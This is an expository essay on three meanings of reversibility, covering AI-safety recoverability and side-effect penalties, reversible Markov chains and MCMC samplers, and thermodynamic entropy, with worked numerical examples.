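# Three meanings of reversibility: an agent's ability to return, reversible Markov chains, and thermodynamic irreversibility

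## One word with three meanings, and the basic models behind them

"Reversible" has different technical meanings in at least three fields. In AI safety, an action is reversible if the agent that took it can get back to where it was. In probability theory, a random process is reversible if its long-run statistics are the same forwards and backwards. In physics, a process is irreversible if it increases total entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer can see. All three meanings relate to undoing something or running time backwards, so they are easy to confuse.

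A stock example in AI safety is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can then clean faster. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used it to introduce negative side effects, which can occur because a designer who rewards only one task implicitly expresses indifference to everything else in the room. *OopsieVerse* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots that handle household objects, shows the same problem in a robot that learns from scratch to place a plate. The robot completed the task safely more than 80% of the time when its reward included a penalty for damage, and almost never when it didn't.

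An event can be reversible in one sense and irreversible in the others. Suppose the vase has fallen on a tiled floor and broken. The robot cannot restore it, a film of the room would look unnatural played backwards, and entropy has risen, so the event is irreversible in all three senses. But if the robot has a dustpan and a cupboard of identical vases, it can put the room back as it was, provided the owner doesn't mind which vase is on the shelf. The film would still look unnatural in reverse, and entropy has still risen, with the tidying adding slightly to the increase.

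An action can also be irreversible for the agent but nearly reversible in the thermodynamic sense. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small test environments for learning agents, including one inspired by Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. Once a box is in a corner, the player can never get it out. But a film of the push played backwards would look ordinary, since it would just show someone pulling a box out of a corner, and on a smooth enough floor the push could generate hardly any heat.

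Safety researchers mostly use "reversibility" to mean the agent's ability to return, for which "recoverability" is a less ambiguous name. *AI Safety Gridworlds* discusses side effects that are "irreversible or difficult to reverse", and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes an agent that gets an extra reward for reversibility and goes around a vase that the ordinary agent breaks. Probabilists mean a symmetry of a random process. The undergraduate textbook *Finite Markov Chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (Pal and Mesikepp, 2025) explains it as a movie that looks the same in either direction, a condition called detailed balance. Physicists have in mind processes such as a gas spreading through a container and not contracting again, the standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023).

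### Markov chains

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. If the number of states is finite, a table of probabilities called the transition matrix fully describes the dynamics. Each row corresponds to a present state, each column corresponds to a next state, and the probabilities in each row add up to one.

Take a door in a draughty corridor. Every minute, a closed door has a 10% chance of blowing open, and an open door has a 30% chance of blowing shut.

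| Now | Closed a minute later | Open a minute later |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Open | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the probabilities further ahead. A door that is closed now will be closed in two minutes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. The first term is the probability that it stays closed, and the second is the probability that it opens and then closes again. The probability that it is closed is 0.804 after three minutes and about 0.75 after ten. If the door starts open, the probability that it is closed rises towards the same 0.75.

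That limit is the chain's stationary distribution, the set of probabilities over states that one step leaves unchanged. Here it is 75% closed and 25% open, and one line of arithmetic confirms it: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. In symbols, with π for the distribution as a row of numbers and P for the matrix, πP = π. The door itself does not come to rest. It goes on swinging for ever, and only the odds of finding it open or closed stay put. The stationary distribution also fixes how long the chain takes to come back to a state. Pal and Mesikepp prove that, when every state can be reached from every other, the average return time is one divided by the state's stationary probability, so a door that is open now will next be open, on average, four minutes from now. (Often it is simply still open after one minute; the average includes the long spells when it has blown shut.)

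The condition in that theorem is called irreducibility. A chain is irreducible if, from any state, it has some chance of reaching any other in a finite number of steps. The door chain is irreducible because it can go from closed to open and from open to closed. A finite irreducible chain has exactly one stationary distribution. Without irreducibility there may be many. For example, if a chain never moves, every distribution is stationary.

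In a stronger wind, an open door also has a 1% chance each minute of coming off its hinges, and nobody ever repairs it. "Off its hinges" is then an absorbing state, one that the chain cannot leave. "Open" and "closed" are now transient, meaning that the chain may leave them and never return. If the new 1% chance reduces the chance of staying open to 69%, a door that starts closed takes 410 minutes on average to come off its hinges. However long this takes, the stationary distribution gives the final result, with all of its probability on "off its hinges" and none on the other two states.

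### Decision processes and policies

A Markov chain has no agent choosing actions, only a matrix of transition probabilities. To ask whether an agent can undo something, we need a model in which it has a choice, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long survey of the field, gives the standard definition. In each state the agent picks an action, the state and action together fix the probabilities of the next state, and the agent receives a reward. The reward determines what the agent will want to do but doesn't affect which states it can reach.

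A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) explains that once the policy is fixed, actions are taken automatically, leaving an ordinary Markov process with rewards. The transition matrix of this process is the average of the actions' transition probabilities, weighted by how often the policy picks each action.

A robot with a screwdriver in the corridor has two actions, "wait" and "rehang the door". Rehanging always works and leaves the door closed. If the robot's policy is always to wait, the result is the chain above, in which the broken door stays broken. If its policy is to rehang the door whenever it is on the floor, the chain becomes irreducible, and the door spends about 75.4% of its time closed, 24.3% open and 0.2% on the floor. A third policy, rehanging a fallen door with probability one half each minute, gives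 a third chain.

The corridor, the wind and the screwdriver are the same in all these cases. Whether "off its hinges" is absorbing depends on which policy is running, so it is a property of the chain. The robot's ability to repair the door is a property of the MDP and exists even if the robot never uses it. Watching one policy, for however long, may therefore not reveal what the agent can undo. An MDP can also have absorbing states, but every action available in such a state must lead back to it. Reinforcement learning uses these states, with a reward of zero, to mark the end of an episode.

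Whether an agent can return to an earlier state depends partly on what the modeller includes in the state. The Markov property holds only if the state contains everything that affects what happens next. If the robot can lose its screwdriver, then "door off, screwdriver in hand" and "door off, screwdriver lost" are different states, and the robot can return only from the first. As the survey points out, a modeller can always restore the Markov property by enlarging the state, up to including the entire past. But with a larger state, the agent has more to put back. If the state includes a complete record of the past, the agent can never return to an earlier state, because the record has grown.

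### Microstates, macrostates and entropy

Physical entropy requires two descriptions of the same system, one complete and one coarse. A microstate is the system's full physical detail, and a macrostate groups many microstates together. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois use five coin flips as an example. The microstate is the exact sequence of flips, and the macrostate is the fraction of heads. HHTHT and HTHHT are therefore different microstates in the same macrostate, which contains all ten sequences with three heads.

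Ludwig Boltzmann's definition of entropy counts them. If Ω is the number of microstates in a macrostate, the entropy of that macrostate is

S = k ln Ω,

where k is a constant that sets the units. The logarithm is there so that entropies add. Put two independent rows of coins side by side and the numbers of microstates multiply, but their logarithms sum. With four coins, the macrostates from no heads to four heads contain 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 microstates. Taking k as 1, all heads has entropy 0 and two heads has entropy ln 6, about 1.79.

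With more coins, a larger share of microstates have close to half heads. *The Statistical Interpretation of Entropy* (Timberlake, 2010), a classroom exercise for students without much mathematics, shows that a random microstate of ten coins has between three and seven heads about 89% of the time. Students then lay out twenty coins, all heads, and repeatedly roll a twenty-sided die and turn over the coin whose number comes up. When seventeen coins show heads, the next roll has a 17 in 20 chance of turning a head into a tail and only a 3 in 20 chance of doing the opposite. These odds alone make the row drift towards an even mixture, which raises its entropy. The mixture still fluctuates, so the entropy occasionally falls.

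The number of heads in this game is an irreducible Markov chain with twenty-one states, so it will eventually return to all heads. The stationary probability of all heads is one in 2²⁰, which by the return-time rule makes the average wait 1,048,576 rolls. With two hundred coins, the average wait is about 10⁶⁰ rolls.

The coins can model a gas if each coin stands for a molecule, with heads for the left half of a box and tails for the right. If two hundred molecules start on the left and end up evenly divided, the entropy of this coarse left-right description rises from 0 to about 136, again with k as 1. In a real gas, the microstate specifies the position and velocity of every molecule. These vary continuously, so physicists can't count microstates. Instead, they measure the volume that a macrostate occupies in the space of all possible microstates and take the logarithm of that. The definition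 otherwise carries over. Swapping two molecules changes the microstate but not the macrostate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, and entropy is a property of the macrostate. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. Under this definition of entropy, the law means that a decrease is overwhelmingly unlikely.

### "Ergodic" has several meanings too

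Papers on all of these subjects use the word "ergodic", and it causes the same kind of trouble as "reversible".

In work on safe exploration, *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) calls an MDP ergodic if any state can be reached from any other under some suitable policy. Informally, the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel object that most exploration algorithms treat this assumption as a harmless technicality, although most physical systems violate it. Their robot helicopter, for example, cannot recover on its own after a crash. This sense of ergodicity is close to irreducibility, but it only requires that a suitable policy exist. The corridor with the screwdriver is therefore ergodic by this definition, even though a robot that always waits produces a chain that is not irreducible.

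Many texts on Markov chains use "ergodic" for convergence, meaning that the chain settles into the same long-run distribution wherever it starts. Reachability alone does not guarantee this. For example, a walker who steps left or right at random on a ring of six positions, numbered 1 to 6 in order, can reach every position from every other. But the walker always alternates between odd and even numbers, so the probabilities never settle. To rule this out, probabilists also require the chain to be aperiodic, meaning that it has no fixed rhythm of this kind.

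The ergodic theorem is that if an irreducible chain runs long enough, the average of any quantity along a single run equals its average over all states, weighted by the stationary distribution. (Physicists call the second an ensemble average, after the idea of a large collection of copies of the system.) The walker on the ring is irreducible, so in the long run it spends a sixth of its time at each position, despite the alternation. The door that nobody repairs is not irreducible, because once it is on the floor it can't reach either of the other states. It still converges to a single distribution from any start, and its time averages still equal the averages weighted by that distribution.

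In statistical mechanics, the condition also concerns time, though the system is deterministic. A system is ergodic if, for almost all starting points, the fraction of time it spends in any region of its state space equals the share of the space that the region occupies. This requirement is strict, and the Stanford Encyclopedia lists systems, including the ideal gas, that fail it but still behave as thermodynamics predicts.

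## Reversible as "the agent can get back"

People deciding what to do have good reason to care whether they can go back, because a mistake does less harm if a later choice can correct it. That later choice does not depend on whether a film of the mistake would look odd in reverse, or on how much heat the mistake gave off.

### What an open option is worth

Suppose an action will prove to be worth either +10 or −8, with equal chance, while doing nothing is worth 0. The agent will learn which tomorrow, before any of the payoff accrues. An agent who acts today and can't undo the action gets ½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) = 1 on average. An agent who waits will act only if the news is good, and gets ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Acting today is also worth 5 if the action can be undone without loss, because the agent will undo it after bad news and get 0. Losing the choice therefore lowers the average payoff by 4. The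 calculation involves no physics, and would be the same for a signed contract, a felled tree or a published secret.

Reversibility can also be partial. If the undo works only with probability p, and a failed undo leaves the full loss, acting today is worth 1 + 4p. If the undo always works but using it subtracts c from the payoff, acting today is worth 5 − c/2 until c reaches 8, when undoing no longer improves the outcome.

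Economists call this gap option value, or quasi-option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a closely related result in the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with a tract of land that a planner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the planner learns the future benefits only at the start of the second period. The option value of leaving the land alone for now is

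E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop]),

where E stands for the average over what the planner might learn. The left-hand term is the average result of choosing after the news, and the right-hand term is the best result of choosing before it. In the example these are 5 and 1. The difference is never negative, since a planner who has heard the news can always make the choice they would have made without it. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, because the calculation uses plain averages throughout.

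Option value requires both flexibility and learning, as Fisher stresses. If no news were coming tomorrow, waiting would be worth 1, the same as acting. If the two possible outcomes were +10 and +2, no news could change the decision, and an undo would be worth nothing. Waiting can also be irreversible. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of postponing controls on greenhouse gases, which avoids an unrecoverable expense but allows warming that may be permanent. The chapter also cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world.

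The theory predicts that people who expect to learn more will commit themselves less today, which Henry called the irreversibility effect. Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested this prediction in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* and found strong support. The effect can fail when the decision is how much to invest rather than whether to invest, though Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the real exceptions are special cases and probably unimportant in practice. In their model, irreversibility means only that today's choice restricts the set of choices available tomorrow.

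### The degree of reversibility

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, put a number on an agent's ability to return. They define the degree of reversibility of an action a in a state s as the highest probability, over all policies, of visiting s again after taking a:

φ(s, a) = sup over π of P(visit s again | take a in s, then follow π).

Here π is a policy, and "sup" means the highest value any policy attains, or the value that the policies approach if none attains it. A second version, φ_K(s, a), counts only visits within K steps, with the action itself as the first step. The action is reversible if φ is 1 and irreversible if φ is 0. If nothing is random, φ can only be 0 or 1.

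Suppose the robot with the screwdriver lifts a closed door off its hinges in the draughty corridor. It can rehang the door on the next step, so φ₁ is 0 but φ₂ is 1. These values are the same for a robot whose policy is to wait for ever, because the definition ranges over every policy. Grinsztajn and colleagues have a separate quantity, φ_π, for the return probability under one fixed policy, and it is 0 for the robot that waits.

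In a harder version of the repair, each attempt to rehang the door has a 50% chance of success, a 10% chance of permanently ruining the frame and a 40% chance of changing nothing. The best policy is to keep trying, which gives φ₂ = 0.5, φ₃ = 0.7 and, with no time limit, φ = 5/6. By the definition, this action is neither reversible nor irreversible. The p in the option-value example is also a degree of reversibility, so an action's value depends directly on how reversible it is.

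The route back is irrelevant. A van that has overshot a house in a one-way street can't back up, but it can drive round the block, and φ is 1 all the same. The fuel it burns on the way doesn't count against it unless the modeller has made the fuel gauge part of the state. (Max Planck's idea of recovery in thermodynamics also leaves the route open, but requires that everything else be back as it was too.)

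Whether an agent can get back depends heavily on the time allowed. Take the twenty coins and the die again, starting from all heads. After the first roll one coin shows tails, and the chance that the next roll turns it back is 1 in 20, so φ₂ is 0.05. But φ is 1, because the row is certain to return to all heads eventually, after an average of about a million rolls. Calling the first roll reversible would be correct, but it wouldn't help an agent with a deadline. In the option-value example, the undo has to work before the payoff accrues, so the relevant quantity is φ_K for a fairly small K.

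### Exploring only where there is a way back

An agent that doesn't yet know its environment has to try things, and some of them may leave it stranded. Moldovan and Abbeel restrict the agent to exploration policies from which it could still get home. They call an exploration policy δ-safe if, when an operator recalls the agent at some time T, there is a return policy that would take it from wherever it is back to its home state with probability at least δ. For their robot helicopter, this means being able to land safely when the fuel runs low. They set δ below 1 because almost any physical system has some tiny chance of breaking, so requiring certainty would rule out nearly every exploration policy.

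Safety in this sense is a property of policies, not of states or actions, because it depends on how often the agent repeats an action. Suppose a rover has a 95% chance of surviving each crossing of a weak ledge. If it is recalled after one outward crossing, it gets home with probability 0.95², or 0.9025. If it is recalled after going out, back and out again, the probability is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. A required safety level of 0.9 therefore allows the single trip but not the repeated one, even though both use the same ledge.

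The agent also needs more than the knowledge that a way back exists. Suppose one road leads home and another leads over a cliff, and the agent can't tell them apart. Whichever road is right, some policy takes it, so the agent's degree of reversibility is 1 in both possible worlds. But the agent must pick one policy without knowing which world it is in, so it has only an even chance of getting home. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that does well across the worlds the agent considers possible.

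They also show that the agent can't simply average its beliefs into one model. If a lift is equally likely to always work or never work, the averaged model contains a lift that works on half of all attempts. An agent planning with this model would be certain it could get home by pressing the button often enough.

Deciding whether δ-safe policies exist is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They first find the best return policy under a pessimistic correction for uncertainty, then choose the best exploration policy that stays within the limit. The stricter condition can reject safe policies, but it never accepts an unsafe one as long as the agent's beliefs about its environment are sound. In simulations that included Martian terrain, their agent explored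 better than standard methods.

### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

δ-safety protects access to one state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show why that is too crude for an agent that is supposed to change things. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and a rule that it must always be able to restore the starting state would forbid the omelette at any price. They instead subtract a penalty from the agent's reward, so that a large enough benefit can justify an irreversible step.

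They start from the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x. R is the highest average value of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y, so the φ of an action is the average reachability of the old state from the states the action may lead to. With γ below 1, slower returns count for less, without a hard limit at K. For example, with γ = 0.9, a state exactly five steps away has reachability 0.9⁵, about 0.59.

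The obvious penalty is 1 − R for the starting state, but with γ = 1 it reaches its maximum at the first irreversible step and stays there, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna (2018), in an *AI Safety* post on the same work, calls this a "what the hell effect": after one irreversible step, the agent has no reason to avoid further damage. The box puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* shows the same problem. The agent can push the box to the right instead of into the corner, but even then it can't get both itself and the box back to where they started. Both pushes therefore get the same penalty, and the agent takes the shorter path, which pushes the box into the corner.

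Relative reachability compares access to all states, not just one. If s is the current state, b is a baseline state and |S| is the number of states, the penalty is

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × the sum over all states x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The penalty is the average loss of access compared with the baseline, and gains in access don't offset losses. Pushing the box into the corner now gets a larger penalty, because the agent can no longer reach any arrangement with the box elsewhere.

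The penalty grows with the damage, but how it grows depends on how the modeller describes the room. Suppose there are a hundred vases that the robot can break but not mend, γ = 1, and we ignore where the robot stands. If the state records only how many vases are intact, there are 101 states, and the penalty is 1/101 for breaking one vase and 100/101 for breaking all of them. If the state records which vases are intact, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, and breaking any one vase puts half of them out of reach. The penalty is then 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten, so it does almost nothing to deter the robot from breaking the other ninety.

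The choice of baseline creates its own incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent irreversible events that it should leave alone. In one test environment, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent that has earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt puts it back, because the vase breaks in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, and by projecting both cases forward to catch delayed effects. With this baseline, relative reachability produced the desired behaviour in their small grid environments.

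Krakovna acknowledges obstacles to using it elsewhere. Realistic environments have too many states to compare, the agent doesn't know them all when training begins, and "doing nothing" may have no clear meaning. People may also care about changes that leave every option open.

### Sorting the tool calls of AI agents

Language-model agents act through tool calls, which are requests to other software to, say, edit a file or book a flight. In 2026 several groups began to sort these calls by whether, and how, an agent or its user can undo them. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) distinguish calls that change nothing, calls with an exact inverse, calls that a further action can acceptably compensate for, and calls with no remedy. They take the idea of compensation from databases, where a long transaction may pair each step with another that compensates for it if a later step fails.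 They argue that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility". For example, if a user changes their mind halfway through a task, the agent cannot recall a payment that has settled, however well it plans. The proof follows almost immediately from the definitions, but the paper's advice to build tools with an undo and leave irreversible steps until last is sensible.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) applies a similar division to agents that operate graphical interfaces. Before a rollback, its system shows the user which effects it can't reverse automatically.

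*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses reversibility to decide whether a tool call may run. Before each call, the program looks for a sequence of calls that would undo it, using a hand-written list of which tools reverse which. Each step in the sequence gets a score from 0 to 1, the lowest score becomes the overall score, and the program blocks any call that scores below 0.8. This resembles a search for the return policy in the definition of φ, but the scores record a human curator's confidence, not a measured probability. Taking the minimum can also overstate how reliable a long sequence is. If three steps each had an independent 90% chance of working, the whole sequence would work only 73% of the time.

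On simulated customer-service tasks, the gate raised the average task reward in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline bookings, it raised the reward for four of the six models, by 0.11 to 0.18 points, but it often lowered the reward for stronger models and on retail tasks. Kang and colleagues haven't established why. Part of the reason may be that some customers want something irreversible done, and a veto blocks it. Task reward also doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevents.

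*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) has the most detailed scheme. It rates 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, since the call has no outside effect | Act | 333 |
| R1 | Restoring a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
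| R2 | A known step to an acceptable equivalent, at limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4 | No recovery is possible | Never act alone | 115 |

The counts are rough. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, only 75 matched the draft, and most of the others came out more severe. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent has the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup meets only the first condition.

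By these ratings, about a fifth of the tools are irreversible, but irreversible calls appear to be much rarer in actual use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts them at 0.8% of almost a million sampled calls. Nearly half of the sampled calls were for software engineering, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified them from limited context. Criteria also differ between groups. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. They disagree about what state the agent has to return to. If that state includes what the customer has read, the agent can't return to it, but correcting a misunderstanding may be close enough for the sender's purposes.

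Sometimes an exact return is not desirable. In one experiment by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file, a second writer added to a different paragraph, and someone then restored the saved original to undo the agent's edit. The file was exactly as it had been, so the return was perfect by the definition of φ, but the second writer's work was gone. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept that work. The owner would have wanted this result, although the file had never been in that state before.

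## Reversible as "the process looks the same run backwards"

A Markov chain is reversible if an observer can't tell whether a recording of it is being played forwards or backwards. This definition doesn't involve getting back to a state that someone wants.

The draughty door passes this test. Once it has settled into its stationary distribution, 75% closed and 25% open, the chance that it opens in a given minute is 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. The chance that it closes is 0.25 × 0.3, which is also 0.075. Playing a log of the door backwards swaps openings and closings, but the two are equally common, so the reversed log has the same statistics.

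The general condition is detailed balance. For every pair of states x and y,

π(x)P(x, y) = π(y)P(y, x).

The left side is the flow from x to y, meaning the probability of being at x and then moving to y. The right side is the flow from y to x. A chain is reversible if some distribution π satisfies all these equations. Any such π is stationary, because summing both sides over all x gives the probability of arriving at y on the left and π(y) on the right. A stationary distribution need not satisfy the equations, because stationarity requires only that the total flow into each state equal the total flow out. On a busy roundabout, for example, cars arrive at each point as often as they leave it, but they all go round the same way.

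### The reversed chain

Bayes' rule gives the transition probabilities of the backward recording. Suppose the chain has settled and is now at x. The probability that it was at y one step ago is

Q(x, y) = π(y)P(y, x) / π(x).

The reversed chain has the same stationary distribution π as the original, and its transition matrix is Q(x, y) = π(y)P(y, x)/π(x). The numerator is the probability of being at y and then moving to x, and the denominator is the probability of being at x. Setting Q(x, y) equal to P(x, y) and multiplying by π(x) gives detailed balance, so the two chains coincide exactly when detailed balance holds. *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (Ellison, Mahoney and colleagues, 2018) shows that under detailed balance a sequence of any length is as probable as its reverse, so a longer recording doesn't help an observer tell which way it is running. When the chains do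 not coincide, the original chain's entropy production measures how much they differ.

*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (Aspnes, 2020) gives an example of a chain that looks quite different run backwards. A counter starts at 0, and at each step it either goes up by one or drops back to 0, with equal probability. A counter at 5 must have been at 4 one step earlier, so the reversed chain always goes from 5 to 4, then to 3, and so on down to 0. From 0 it jumps to a random height and starts counting down again. An observer could tell which chain it was from a few steps.

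### Checking the loops

Andrey Kolmogorov found a test that doesn't require knowing π. An irreducible chain with a stationary distribution is reversible if and only if, around every loop of states, the product of the transition probabilities is the same in both directions. For a loop of three states this means

P(a, b)P(b, c)P(c, a) = P(a, c)P(c, b)P(b, a).

Detailed balance implies the criterion because multiplying its equations around a loop puts each π once on either side, where they cancel.

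A random walk on a graph is reversible in this sense. Suppose four rooms are connected by doorways between A and B, B and C, C and A, and C and D. At each step, a walker leaves through one of the room's doorways, chosen at random. Starting from A, the probability of going round the loop through B and then C is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12, and the probability of going the other way is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, also 1/12. The stationary probabilities are proportional to the number of doorways in each room: 2/8 for A, 2/8 for B, 3/8 for C and 1/8 for D. With these probabilities, the chance of crossing any given doorway at each step is 1/8 in each direction.

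The second hand of a clock is not a reversible Markov chain, even though it returns to every position once a minute. It has sixty positions and always moves to the next one, so the product of the transition probabilities around the dial is 1 clockwise and 0 anticlockwise. Its stationary distribution is uniform, and its reversed chain is a hand that runs anticlockwise. A random walk on a ring is also not reversible if it is more likely to step in one direction than the other.

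A chain whose states form a line has no loops to check. *Markov chains at the onset of non-reversibility* (2026) points out that such a chain is always reversible, because after crossing a link in one direction it must cross back before it can cross that way again. The number of heads in the row of twenty coins is such a chain, because each roll changes it by one. Detailed balance describes the chain only after it has settled, so a recording that starts from all heads can still drift visibly towards a mixture. In a long enough recording of the settled chain, the row very occasionally climbs to all heads and falls again, and the climbs look like the falls played backwards.

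Conversely, a process can be in a steady state and still have a direction. Ellison and colleagues describe a grinder that continuously takes in whole glass and lets out pieces small enough to pass through a sieve. After a while the mix of sizes inside stops changing, yet each piece only gets smaller. Their survey of processes with hidden internal states found that most were irreversible in this sense.

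### What detailed balance is good for

Finding a stationary distribution normally means solving one equation per state. For a reversible chain, the ratio π(y)/π(x) is P(x, y)/P(y, x), so we can start at any state and work outwards. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm uses the same fact to build a chain with a chosen stationary distribution. Suppose we want a walker to visit states in proportion to some score f. In the simplest version, the walker is as likely to propose a move from x to y as from y to x, and accepts a move to y with probability f(y)/f(x), or always if that ratio is above 1. If f(x) is 4 and f(y) is 1, it accepts a quarter of the proposals to go to y and all the proposals to come back. The flows balance, since 4 × 1/4 = 1 × 1. The algorithm uses only ratios of scores, so it works when there are too many states to list.

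Reversibility also makes it easier to tell how fast a chain settles. The eigenvalues of the transition matrix are the factors by which deviations from the stationary distribution shrink at each step, and a reversible chain has only real eigenvalues. For the door, the relevant eigenvalue is 0.6, so a door that starts closed is closed after t minutes with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6ᵗ. The second hand has complex eigenvalues, and its probabilities cycle forever without settling.

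Nobody can compute the eigenvalues of a large chain directly, but they can be bounded if the chain is reversible. For each set of states that holds at most half of the stationary probability, there is some chance that a settled chain inside the set leaves it on the next step. The conductance Φ is the smallest such chance over all these sets. The Cheeger inequality, which Aspnes states for reversible chains, places the second-largest eigenvalue between 1 − 2Φ and 1 − Φ²/2. For the door, Φ is 0.3, so the bounds are 0.4 and 0.955. They are loose, but they show that a chain without bottlenecks can't be very slow.

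### Samplers that do without it

A Markov chain that fails detailed balance is harder to analyse, but statisticians can still use it to draw samples from complicated distributions. *Improving Asymptotic Variance of MCMC Estimators* argues that a chain used for sampling only has to keep the target distribution stationary.

Reversibility can be a handicap. The textbook *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) explains that reversible chains can behave like random walks and keep returning to places they have just left. One remedy is "lifting", which adds a direction to the state. On a ring of 100 positions, a walker who tosses a coin at each step needs on the order of 100² steps before the starting point no longer noticeably affects where the walker is likely to be. A lifted walker, who keeps going the same way and turns round only occasionally, needs on the order of 100. *Relaxation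 times of non-reversible Markov processes* (2026) proves that lifting gives this square-root saving on rings and their higher-dimensional versions. *Limitations of nonreversible lifts for subgeometric diffusions* (2026) builds on a result by Eberle and Lörler that lifting can reduce the relaxation time, a measure of how long a chain takes to settle, to about its square root at best.

A square-root speedup saves a lot of time when the reversible chain is slow. In *Lifting the fog* (2026), a lifted chain simulated a system of particles close to forming droplets. It outperformed the standard reversible algorithm by a factor of 100 with 10,000 particles and by a factor of 1,000 with 100,000.

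Whether abandoning detailed balance helps depends on the design of the chain. *Acceleration of convergence to equilibrium in Markov chains by breaking detailed balance* (2016) finds that it never slows convergence in the particle systems studied. But *On the convergence time of some non-reversible Markov chain Monte Carlo methods* (2018) identifies samplers, built on Metropolis–Hastings, that give less variable long-run averages but converge more slowly, sometimes dramatically.

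### Reversible policies in reinforcement learning

Some work in reinforcement learning uses "reversible" exactly as probabilists do. Much of it concerns temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates each state's value, the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state under its policy. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, TD learning shifts its estimate V(s) towards r + γV(s′), where γ is the discount factor. If a neural network produces the estimates, they can diverge, because the updates don't necessarily reduce any overall measure of error.

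Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proves that for a reversible policy, temporal difference (TD) updates reduce a measure of error, on average over the stationary distribution. The measure combines the error in the values, with weight 1 − γ, and the error in the differences between successive values, with weight γ. TD learning is not normally true gradient descent, because each update adjusts the estimate for the state the agent is leaving but ignores how the estimate for the next state will change. Under detailed balance, every transition is as common as its reverse, and the reverse transitions supply the missing half of the gradient. With small enough steps, the estimates will usually settle at a local minimum of the error.

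Ollivier uses "reversible policy" to mean a policy that produces a reversible Markov chain in a given environment, and admits that the phrase is an abuse of language. Whether a policy qualifies depends on the environment as well as the policy. Ollivier also discusses state spaces with "reversible moves", in which the agent can immediately undo any step. If a robot patrols a ring of rooms and can walk either way, all its moves are reversible. But a policy of always going clockwise is not reversible, because the robot would go counterclockwise if the process were run backwards. On a map with reversible moves, an agent that chooses its next position directly can use the Metropolis–Hastings construction to keep its policy reversible. Ollivier acknowledges that the condition is hard to meet in other settings.

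Brandfonbrener and Bruna (2019) relax the requirement that the chain be reversible in *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning*. They define a reversibility coefficient, which is infinite for a reversible chain and falls as the chain departs from detailed balance. They prove that the estimates converge to the true values if the coefficient is large enough compared with a measure of how unevenly the network responds to updates. The proof requires a network with at least as many parameters as states, which rules out most large problems.

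Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie (2025), in *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains*, study an agent that learns about one chain from data generated by another. They compare the ratios P(x, y)/P(y, x) in the two chains. If these never differ by more than a factor c, learning converges for any discount factor γ below 2/(c + 1), which is 0.8 when c = 1.5. They also remark that the chain the agent is learning about need not satisfy detailed balance, as long as each of its transitions has some chance of happening in reverse.

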